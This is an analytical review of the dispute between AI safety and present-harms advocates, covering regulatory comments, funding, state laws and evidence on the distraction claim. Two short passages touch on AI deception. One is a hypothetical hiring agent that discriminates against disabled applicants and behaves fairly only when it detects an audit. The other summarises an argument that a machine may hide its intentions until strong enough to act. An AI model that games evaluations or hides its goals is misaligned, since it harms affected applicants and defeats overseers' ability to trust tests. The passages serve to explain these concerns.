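American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite written comments and consider them before making the rule final. Some researchers fear that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the staff to answer, a tactic known as information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in 40 AI-related federal consultations run by ten agencies.

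The researchers gathered 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, mass mailings and submissions shorter than two pages. They then used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited, and compared its output with about 100 comments they had annotated by hand. They also adjusted for comment length, since longer comments have room for more citations.

In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited laws and court cases at more than three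 times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

The researchers also found no reliable difference between types of organisation in how much they cited their own work, though they had expected companies to do it more. Of 779 organisations, 38 made 55% of all self-citations, and these included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, and this share did not depend on who was commenting.

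Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for information capture. This is reasonable within limits, but citations are an imperfect measure of useful evidence. A developer can describe how its own model works without citing anything, and officials may value that description because nobody else could have written it. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. The paper also goes too far in calling civil society groups "honest brokers" for citing many kinds of source, since a group can choose all of its sources to support a conclusion it had already reached.

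The study also reveals little about which risks get attention, because it did not sort the evidence by risk. It excluded comments that were too short, most of which came from individuals. Someone who lost work to an image generator may need only a paragraph to say so, and an agency that wants citations will probably give that paragraph little weight.

### Protective technologies and the law

Companies can also use technical work to change how the law applies to them. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines technologies that companies present as protecting privacy, fairness or safety. It distinguishes technologies that help a company avoid existing rules from those that help it influence future ones. The distinction comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software designed to escape copyright law.

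Their example of avoidance is a 2018 agreement between Google and Mastercard. Google wanted to know whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. The companies encrypted their records and used a method that finds matches between the encrypted lists, so neither had to show the other its customers' details. Privacy laws generally apply to data that identifies a person. A company can argue that encrypted records don't identify anyone, and so gain much of the commercial value of sharing data with fewer legal duties.

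Safety evaluations are one way companies influence future rules. Several developers have voluntary policies that promise extra precautions if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to support these promises. Yet when California considered a safety bill for frontier models in 2024, Anthropic argued that the newness of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also help fund the science through the AI Safety Fund, which supports outside research on evaluation, and Meta has given grants to university researchers for new tests. Yew and Judge worry that officials will keep waiting for the science to mature while voluntary policies take the place of law.

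The two positions can be consistent, because a test can be good enough to act on without being accurate enough for a law to specify its exact settings. But a bill could require companies to run tests and let a regulator update the methods. The argument that testing methods are immature is therefore much stronger against detailed technical rules than against any binding duty to test.

Yew and Judge say that these technologies may still protect people. Encryption keeps messages from criminals even if it also spares a company some legal costs, and an evaluation can find a real danger even if its developer mentions it to lobbyists. Their evidence is public statements and business incentives, so it shows how companies could benefit but not that lawmakers would otherwise have acted differently. Both researchers are affiliated with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a leading institution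 in the safety camp, so criticism of how companies use "safety" does not come only from present-harm advocates.

### The money behind both camps

Each camp has accused the other of serving rich interests, and both have taken money that could support the accusation. In 2019, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each promised up to $10 million for research on fairness in AI. Two months earlier, Amazon had disputed findings by Joy Buolamwini and a colleague that its face-analysis software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. The foundation chose the projects without Amazon, which limited the company's control, but Amazon still helped direct attention to fairness as a technical problem that better software might solve. Also in 2019, Facebook gave $7.5 million to the Technical University of Munich for an institute on AI ethics. The founders of the AI Now Institute worked at Google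 and Microsoft when they set it up.

The safety camp depends more on philanthropy. Its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk. It has also been a major funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows to work on technology policy in Congress and federal agencies. Few congressional offices can afford an AI expert, so the fellows fill a gap, but whoever funds them also influences which kind of expert an office gets.

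These donors have other ties to the companies besides Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board after Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined Anthropic. Companies have also paid for fellows more directly. In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped fund a group of AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association.

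Foundations also support the present-harms camp. Timnit Gebru's institute started with $3.7 million from funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In late 2023, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. The Omidyar Network, which joined that pledge and helped fund the research by Strauss and colleagues, draws on the fortune of eBay's founder.

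Industrial selection can happen with any of this money. A foundation worried about extinction will fund people who share that worry, and one worried about discrimination will do the same, even if neither expects a profit. A donor who owns part of an AI company also has a conflict of interest. This conflict would matter most if groups funded by the donor supported a rule that helped the company and did little for safety. If they supported a rule that cost the company money, the donor's investment would poorly explain their position.

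### The renamed safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names but kept testing for several kinds of catastrophe, so the present-harms camp lost more than the safety camp.

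Industry had something to gain from the change, because tests for discrimination can embarrass a company already selling the product, while a government check for biological weapons may reassure its customers. Yew and Judge write that OpenAI and Anthropic have supported the British institute financially, and that it often does not publish its results. The British government also announced a partnership with Anthropic on the day of the renaming. But none of this shows that a company asked for the change, and in October 2024 many of the largest developers had urged Congress to make the American institute permanent. They appear to have wanted a government body that could test models but not block them, and they had one both before and after the name change.

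National security explains which subjects survived, but it explains the timing less well, because both institutes were already testing for help with cyberattacks and weapons in 2024. Intelligence officials have since become more prominent in American AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the White House task force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American centre's staff now report to the White House, and the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. These developments came more than a year after the renaming, so they cannot have caused it, but they make the centre's findings much harder for outsiders to check.

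The election is the best explanation in the United States. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI within hours of taking office, and his administration associated AI safety with censorship and excessive regulation. The election also brought technology investors such as David Sacks into the White House, so industry may have had some influence. That influence would have come from investors who disliked safety rules, not from the developers who had wanted to keep the institute.

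Britain's renaming is harder to explain. The Labour government had kept the old name for its first seven months in office. It made the change less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration and within days of Britain and the United States refusing to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain the timing, and a wish to attract AI companies would explain the partnership with Anthropic. Internal government emails and drafts could show which mattered more.

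### Risks without a rich sponsor

Some risks have few well-funded advocates in either camp or in industry. One is deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because a machine does the work. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found only ten on effects on people's thinking or mental health, and none on deskilling. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common safety subjects, so academic researchers still study the present-harms camp's main concern.

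Commercial incentives probably contribute to this gap, since the obvious remedy for overreliance on a chatbot is to use it less, which no company wants to promote. Chalkidis and Søgaard also suggest other causes, one of which is that deskilling is hard to measure. A researcher can collect a thousand insulting chatbot answers in an afternoon, while finding out whether doctors have become worse at diagnosis may take years. Psychologists and educators also study these effects and publish elsewhere. Addiction to chatbots has attracted more attention than deskilling because grieving families have sued developers.

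*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that technical safety research also neglects AI's effects on work. It cites a study in which advertisements for online writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, relative to jobs involving more manual work. Unions campaign on the subject, but Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that takes up workers' rights, had far less money in mid-2026 than Leading the Future.

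The people who label training data and moderate violent content have even less influence. Reuel and colleagues found that only 8% of developers' reports mentioned these workers' conditions. Outside researchers provide some of the information about bias that developers leave out, but they can do little here because they need developers to disclose how many workers they used, in which countries and for what tasks.

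## Does concern about extinction draw attention from present harms?

Critics of the safety camp say that data workers and other people whom AI already harms get so little attention because warnings of extinction distract from them. This distraction claim spread in 2023, after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

### Four premises in one accusation

The claim combines four premises:

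1. Officials, journalists and researchers have limited attention.
2. Talk of existential risk takes some of that attention from present harms.
3. Companies promote such talk because it suits them.
4. Policy therefore neglects present harms.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, argues that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms. It points out that "Governments only pass a certain number of laws each year" and that academics cannot study every danger. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a prominent subject tends to become more prominent. The essay adds that rules written with superintelligence in mind may suit other problems badly. For instance, limits on releasing open models could make AI less transparent and help monopolies. The writers would let research on existential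 risk continue, but they object to ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

Joy Buolamwini made a similar point that October, saying that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Other critics stress the companies' motives. After Britain's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She warned that if industry set the tone, regulation would entrench the industry's interests.

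The third premise is independent of the others, because a sincere warning takes up as much of a legislator's time as a cynical one, and a company may try to distract officials and fail. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the July essay, is a vice president at Google, so at least one senior person in the industry was arguing against talk of extinction.

Even when total attention is limited, two AI risks can both gain attention at the expense of other subjects. Suppose a committee holds 40 hearings a year, two of them on AI and both about discrimination. After a wave of extinction warnings, six of the 40 are on AI, three about discrimination and three about catastrophe. Discrimination's share of the AI hearings has halved, but the committee now spends more time on it, and the added AI hearings have replaced hearings on other subjects, such as roads. Showing distraction requires evidence that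 the amount of attention to present harms fell, or that it would have risen further without the warnings.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analyzed the claim in more detail. They considered four alleged effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, executives who dominate the debate while advocating self-regulation, companies that steer discussion to the future, and politicians who legislate for the future. They asked whether each effect existed, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction.

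Risto Uuk and his co-authors judged the claim that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms largely unsupported, but conceded that some distraction was possible. Removing bias from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about loss of control. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so their paper comes partly from the side accused of causing the distraction.

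### Extinction headlines and public concern

The best experimental evidence concerns the general public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one experiment.

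Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

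The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The number in brackets is a p-value, adjusted for testing many hypotheses. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. A dash means the article gives no result for that combination.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
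|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants in the third experiment also answered on a ten-point scale, where the effect was weaker (+0.31, adjusted p = 0.25). Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

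The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one from each category. But that experiment had no British participants, so it is a weaker check on whether the headlines distracted Britons.

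The method also limits what the results mean. Participants saw a few headlines once, but a news story can run for months. They could also rate both dangers 9 out of 10, whereas an official who spends an afternoon on one can't spend it on the other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on a forum popular in the safety camp, took the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", though it accepts that distraction sometimes happens. That conclusion is too strong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more accurately says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions, funding and regulators' attention.

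A much smaller experiment, with 82 people, varied the order of the questions. Participants who answered questions about AI safety first were no less concerned about bias afterwards, and they gave more support to policies against it (β = 0.23). Starting with bias did not reduce concern about safety either. People who worried about one also tended to worry about the other, with a modest correlation of 0.28. The increase in support is weak evidence because the experiment compared three attitudes in two directions, and with six independent comparisons there is about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant by chance alone.

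### Why legislators may react differently

Legislators must choose what to work on, and they hear from lobbyists, party leaders and donors as well as reading headlines. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a leading AI think tank to test what catches legislators' attention. They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, sending some a story about AI, others expert information, and a control group only background on the think tank. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher with the story and 28% higher with the expert information. An ethical framing drew as much engagement as an economic one.

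A vivid story can therefore shift legislators' attention, which makes distraction possible. But the experiment did not compare a story about extinction with one about discrimination, so it cannot show that distraction happened. A similar experiment with those two stories would test the claim more directly than any survey of the public.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* describes pressures that a headline experiment leaves out. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislative offices and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Legislators from both parties cooperated on AI while it was new and neither party was associated with it. Cooperation grew harder as AI was linked to issues that already divided the parties and lobbying became more coordinated. Only about 2% of invited offices took part in the survey, so the case studies are stronger evidence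 than it is.

Economic and geopolitical concerns also compete with present harms for policymakers' attention. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a study of American policy documents and public debate, found that social and ethical questions received a good deal of attention, but that policymakers often treated them as part of concerns about economic innovation and geopolitical competition. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports that state committees on AI named risks such as data leaks, overreliance and job losses but discussed the benefits in far more depth. These studies suggest that economic growth is more likely than human extinction to draw a committee's attention from present harms such as discrimination.

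*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes three narratives that compete to guide governments. One belongs to the safety camp, another to the present-harms camp, and the third presents AI as a leap for civilisation that regulation would only hold back. The claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms leaves out this third narrative, although both camps have lost arguments to its supporters.

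### Early indicators from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues relied partly on evidence that Erich Grunewald gathered in late 2023. Grunewald, who worked on AI governance and was closer to the safety camp, looked for signs that attention to present harms had fallen since extinction became a news story that spring, and found few.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, and several well-known critics of the industry gained Twitter followers faster than before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave multi-year grants of $1.33 million to Buolamwini's organisation and $1.1 million to Timnit Gebru's.

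Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of general interest in AI. In his statistical model, more searches about existential risk went with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League (0.3 standard deviations) and fewer about copyright (−0.3). Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumed that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which he acknowledged was unrealistic.

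These indicators show that interest in present harms did not collapse during 2023, but they could miss a smaller loss. ChatGPT was raising interest in everything connected with AI, and present harms might have gained more without competition from extinction risk. Grants also take months to arrange, so funders may have decided on an August award before the extinction statement. Grunewald himself came to think the dispute unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would have little reason to accuse each other of distraction.

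### The laws that American states passed

Three more years of legislation are a better test of the fourth premise. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts the 144 AI laws that American states enacted in 2025, out of 1,208 bills.

| Main effect of the law | Number |
|---|---|
| Restricts conduct with AI, above all making or sharing deepfakes | 67 |
| Places duties on private developers or deployers | 28 |
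| Places no duties on anyone, for example by creating a study group | 27 |
| Places duties only on public bodies | 22 |

Only two of the 144 were laws on the safety of frontier models, one in California and one in New York, so legislators clearly did not abandon present harms for extinction. But a large number of laws on present harms can still fail to address the present-harms camp's main concern. Most deepfake laws punish the person who makes or shares a fake, not the company that built the tool, and they do nothing about a biased hiring program.

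States passed 159 AI laws in 2025 by the broader count in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues), which also found that all of the dozens of comprehensive bills against algorithmic discrimination failed. The trend continued in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. But it also described a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, after Colorado cut back its 2024 law.

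Frontier safety laws advanced slowly over the same period. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois joined California and New York in adopting one and added a requirement for independent audits. Someone who believes the distraction claim could point out that states gained three laws on catastrophic risk while losing their broadest law on discrimination.

Other causes explain the losses better, although the timing fits the claim. Brennen and colleagues attribute the retreat partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that governors vetoed or derailed earlier, wider bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, because they considered the bills too onerous for the industry. Governors had the same worry about a broad bill on catastrophic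 risk.

Discrimination bills also reached the legislative agenda. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classifies 11.7% of the year's state AI bills as concerning automated or high-risk decisions and another 9.6% as concerning employment, compared with 5.4% for AI safety and 2.9% for frontier models. Lawmakers wrote dozens of bills on the subject, so advocates had their attention. Advocates later failed to persuade governors and legislators, who weighed the bills against the cost to business and the politics of diversity.

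The same states also tended to act on both kinds of risk. In 2025, California and New York passed their frontier laws and became the first states to regulate companion chatbots. If the two subjects competed strongly for legislators' time, a state that passed one law should have been less likely to pass the other. This comparison is limited because California passes more AI laws than any other state and has the staff to do so. In a small legislature that meets for two months a year, a frontier bill might well displace another bill.

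### Whether companies promote the fear

The evidence for the third premise, which is about motive, is mixed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, but most leaders of the largest technology companies have dismissed the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. In 2023 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has perhaps gained more from AI than any other company, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

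Sam Altman's statements about extinction changed as OpenAI grew. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023 he was saying he did not expect extinction, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention it. Talk of extinction may have helped OpenAI attract staff and money early on by making its work sound momentous. It became less useful once the company had customers to reassure and regulators to worry about. Altman may also simply have changed his mind.

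Companies oppose rules on catastrophic risk as well as rules on present harms. Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful models. In December 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, criticised state proposals on frontier safety, chatbots and digital replicas together. Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that the association complained of overly broad definitions, complex compliance requirements and expansive liability, and asked for one national approach. If the industry wanted legislators to concentrate on catastrophe, it would have had reason to welcome some of these bills.

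Proponents of the distraction claim answer that companies want to discuss extinction risk without being regulated for it. An executive who warns of extinction, they argue, looks responsible, gets invited to summits, and can then offer voluntary tests in place of binding rules. On this view, signing the extinction statement and opposing SB 1047 are parts of the same strategy.

This version is more plausible than the original, and it explains why a company might talk about a danger while opposing laws against it. But companies also prefer voluntary measures against discrimination, as IBM's submission to the White House showed, so the preference does not show that they talk about extinction to avoid regulation. Better evidence would be a company that raised catastrophic risk to delay or weaken a bill on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies consistently steer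 discussion towards the future. Their main counterexample is that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". This is weak evidence, because a company will say that in any public scandal, whatever it tells legislators.

They also argue that the strategy would be risky, because frightening the public about AI may bring more regulation. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi offer slight support. Extinction headlines raised participants' estimates of AI's capability to do immediate harm in the first experiment and did not clearly lower them in any experiment.

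### The complaint in reverse

Some in the safety camp make the opposite complaint, that present harms crowd out catastrophic ones. They can point to Meta, whose then president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, urged people to concentrate on "current problems" such as detecting AI-generated content instead of "speculative future risks". Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* doubts that Meta cared much about present harms and suggests that a quarrel between the two camps suited the company. The essay's writer belongs to the safety camp and has no direct evidence of Meta's intention. The same lack of evidence weakens the distraction claim.

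Governments have also shifted their attention away from catastrophic risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that international AI meetings focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers turned away from existential risks at the 2025 Paris summit. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as harmful.

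The public also prioritises present harms. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to build demand for measures against larger risks. If that works, attention to present harms will help the safety camp, but a campaign about children and chatbots could just as easily lead to a law that does nothing about larger risks.

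The reverse complaint, that concern about present harms draws attention from catastrophic risk, fails for much the same reasons as the original. Catastrophic risk received less attention at the Paris summit while governments were turning to growth and competition, and there is little evidence that concern about discrimination displaced it. When Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes soon afterwards, present-harm advocates lost more than safety advocates did.

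### Where one risk does displace another

The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of a trade-off between attention to extinction and attention to present harms. Of its four round tables on risk, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The summit lasted only two days, so each session on loss of control left less time to discuss discrimination. The British government said it did not mean to belittle present harms, which it thought existing international processes and national laws could handle better. This is a fair reason to specialise, but only if those processes and laws do address the harms.

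Kak was therefore right about the summit's priorities, but the programme does not support her charge of complete capture. A House of Lords committee did not follow the summit's lead. It called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, though it would not rule out catastrophe. Poorer countries had little say in setting either the extinction agenda or the present-harms agenda. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, adds that neither emphasis captures harms in those countries, such as the disinformation campaigns Kenya suffered before large language models arrived.

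The evidence is consistent with a narrow version of the distraction claim, in which one risk can displace another when an institution has a fixed number of summit sessions, researchers at a testing institute or grants in a foundation's yearly budget. The experiments and state laws do not fit the broader claim that fear of extinction makes the public or legislators forget present harms. Particular executives may at times have spread this fear to avoid regulation, most plausibly in 2023, but this does not describe the industry as a whole, because its largest firms mostly deny the danger and lobby against rules on both kinds of risk.

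## How far the two groups differ in goals, evidence and methods

The distraction claim is the most public part of a dispute that also covers moral values, evidence, causes and remedies. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just joined OpenAI for a year, used to think "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström considers this exaggerated, but less so than he would like. He expected each camp to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that nearly all such demands came from the present-harms camp. Safety researchers he spoke to hardly ever objected to the other camp's work, only to its insistence that talk of extinction is harmful. Häggström, a mathematician, says his own sympathies lie mostly with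 the safety camp.

### A hiring agent that hides its bias

Suppose a large employer uses an AI agent to read job applications and choose whom to interview. The agent invites 30% of applicants who mention no disability, but only 18% of equally qualified applicants who mention one. An auditor sends it 400 invented applications, half of which mention a disability. The agent detects that it is being tested and invites 30% of each group, so it passes.

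A safety researcher would probably investigate the concealment first, because an agent that can fool an employment auditor might also fool a test of whether it would help somebody make a biological weapon. The researcher might make the invented applications gradually more realistic to see when the agent's behaviour changes, and look inside the model for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. They might also check whether the developer's training had rewarded the agent for passing audits.

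An investigator from the present-harms camp would start with the rejected applicants, asking how many lost an interview and whether anyone has told them. The investigator would also ask whose past hiring decisions the agent learned from, and why the employer could use it on people who had no say and no way to appeal. They would demand the employer's records of real decisions and want the employer to stop using the agent in the meantime.

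Each investigation would supply something the other lacks. Investigators can calculate the gap between 30% and 18% from the records without understanding the model, even if the agent passes every test by deception. But they can do so only after the agent has rejected real people. To find out in advance whether a repaired agent is fair, someone has to devise a test it cannot recognise.

### People harmed now and the possible loss of everyone

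AI's present harms often fall on people who were already disadvantaged and had no part in building it. Bristow and colleagues describe the present-harms camp's values as egalitarian or prioritarian, giving extra weight to those who have least. On this view, a lost interview matters more for a disabled applicant with no other prospects than for someone with five offers. The harm is also already happening, and a society that waits to deal with every possible catastrophe before pursuing justice may never pursue it.

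The safety camp can reply that extinction would kill everyone the present-harms camp wants to protect, and that no later reform could undo it. Even a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Some in the camp also count the people who would otherwise live in the distant future, a view associated with longtermism. Häggström still accepts that argument but has become less keen to use it in public, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

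The figure of 80 million assumes a 1% chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. If the chance were one in a million, the expected death toll would be 8,000, and the case for putting extinction first would be much weaker. Bristow and colleagues consider the likelihood of uncontrollable AI one of the root differences between the camps, so people who seem to disagree about the worth of a disadvantaged applicant may instead disagree about a probability. But two people who both accept the 1% may still differ in their values, and disagree about whether preventing a possible disaster justifies leaving a known injustice in place for another year.

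A person can give one danger priority and still take the other seriously. Geoffrey Hinton has said that machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström complains that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres quoted only the first half of this statement.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety, AI ethics and neighbouring fields for *Studying People to Study AI*. Respondents rated four dangers and judged both biased decisions and human extinction to be high risks. Technical, social and governance researchers agreed closely about severity. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the most hostile people in either camp, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the fields together.

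### Documented cases, forecasts and model tests

The present-harms camp can point to wrongful arrests and refused loans. An investigator can interview the people affected, inspect the records and compare error rates between groups. Nobody can do this for extinction, so critics distrust any number put on the risk. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

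The safety camp answers that people have to judge this danger from arguments and warning signs, since nobody would be left to document the first case. Häggström sets out the argument in three premises:

1. It is possible to build a machine far better than humans at the mental skills needed to take over the world.
2. Developers can do so in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless they make sure that the machine's goals fit human interests, it may develop very different goals and put them first.

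For the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search and is unlikely to have found the best possible design. For the third, he argues that a machine can be highly intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, because intelligence does not bring human values with it. He adds that most goals are easier to achieve if the machine keeps running, acquires resources and conceals its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. He also cites early signs of deception in GPT-4, including an experiment on insider trading.

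This argument gives a good reason to study the danger but doesn't establish how likely it is. The word "may" in the third premise could mean anything from near certainty to one chance in a million. Disaster also requires that nobody notice the problem and stop the machine in time. Model tests can reduce the uncertainty by showing whether systems already deceive their users, although an agent that deceives people in an experiment might not manage it for months in the real world.

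Safety researchers differ even from other AI experts in their views on catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which experts rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers averaged more than 3.2. Of all respondents, 43% agreed with the statement and 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The survey did not treat present-harms researchers as a separate group, so it cannot measure the distance between the two camps.

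Researchers also disagree about which methods produce good evidence. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, social researchers rated studies of people as more useful than methods such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers had the same preference, but it was weaker. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another, from industry, called some benchmark scores "totally arbitrary". In the hiring example, conversations with ten rejected applicants might uncover a form of discrimination that no benchmark covers, but they could not show how often it happens.

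### How demands for evidence can delay rules

Both camps lose if officials insist on conclusive evidence before they regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example of each camp's concerns being dismissed. Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk, wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre, similarly dismissed concern about discrimination, saying "There really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination."

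Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is a poor guide because some problems are much easier to find than others. Researchers can easily detect a model that insults a minority, but it is harder to detect that models trained not to do this still associate different groups with different words and ideas. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Companies also withhold some of what they learn. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

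Industries have exploited such gaps before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

Casper and colleagues propose separating rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is the second. Weak evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require the label, which supplies the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They answer the objection that these would burden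 developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding ones.

The distinction is useful, but the comparison with tobacco is limited because scientists already had strong evidence against smoking in 1965, and nobody has comparable evidence about extinction from AI. It shows that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who demands evidence is stalling.

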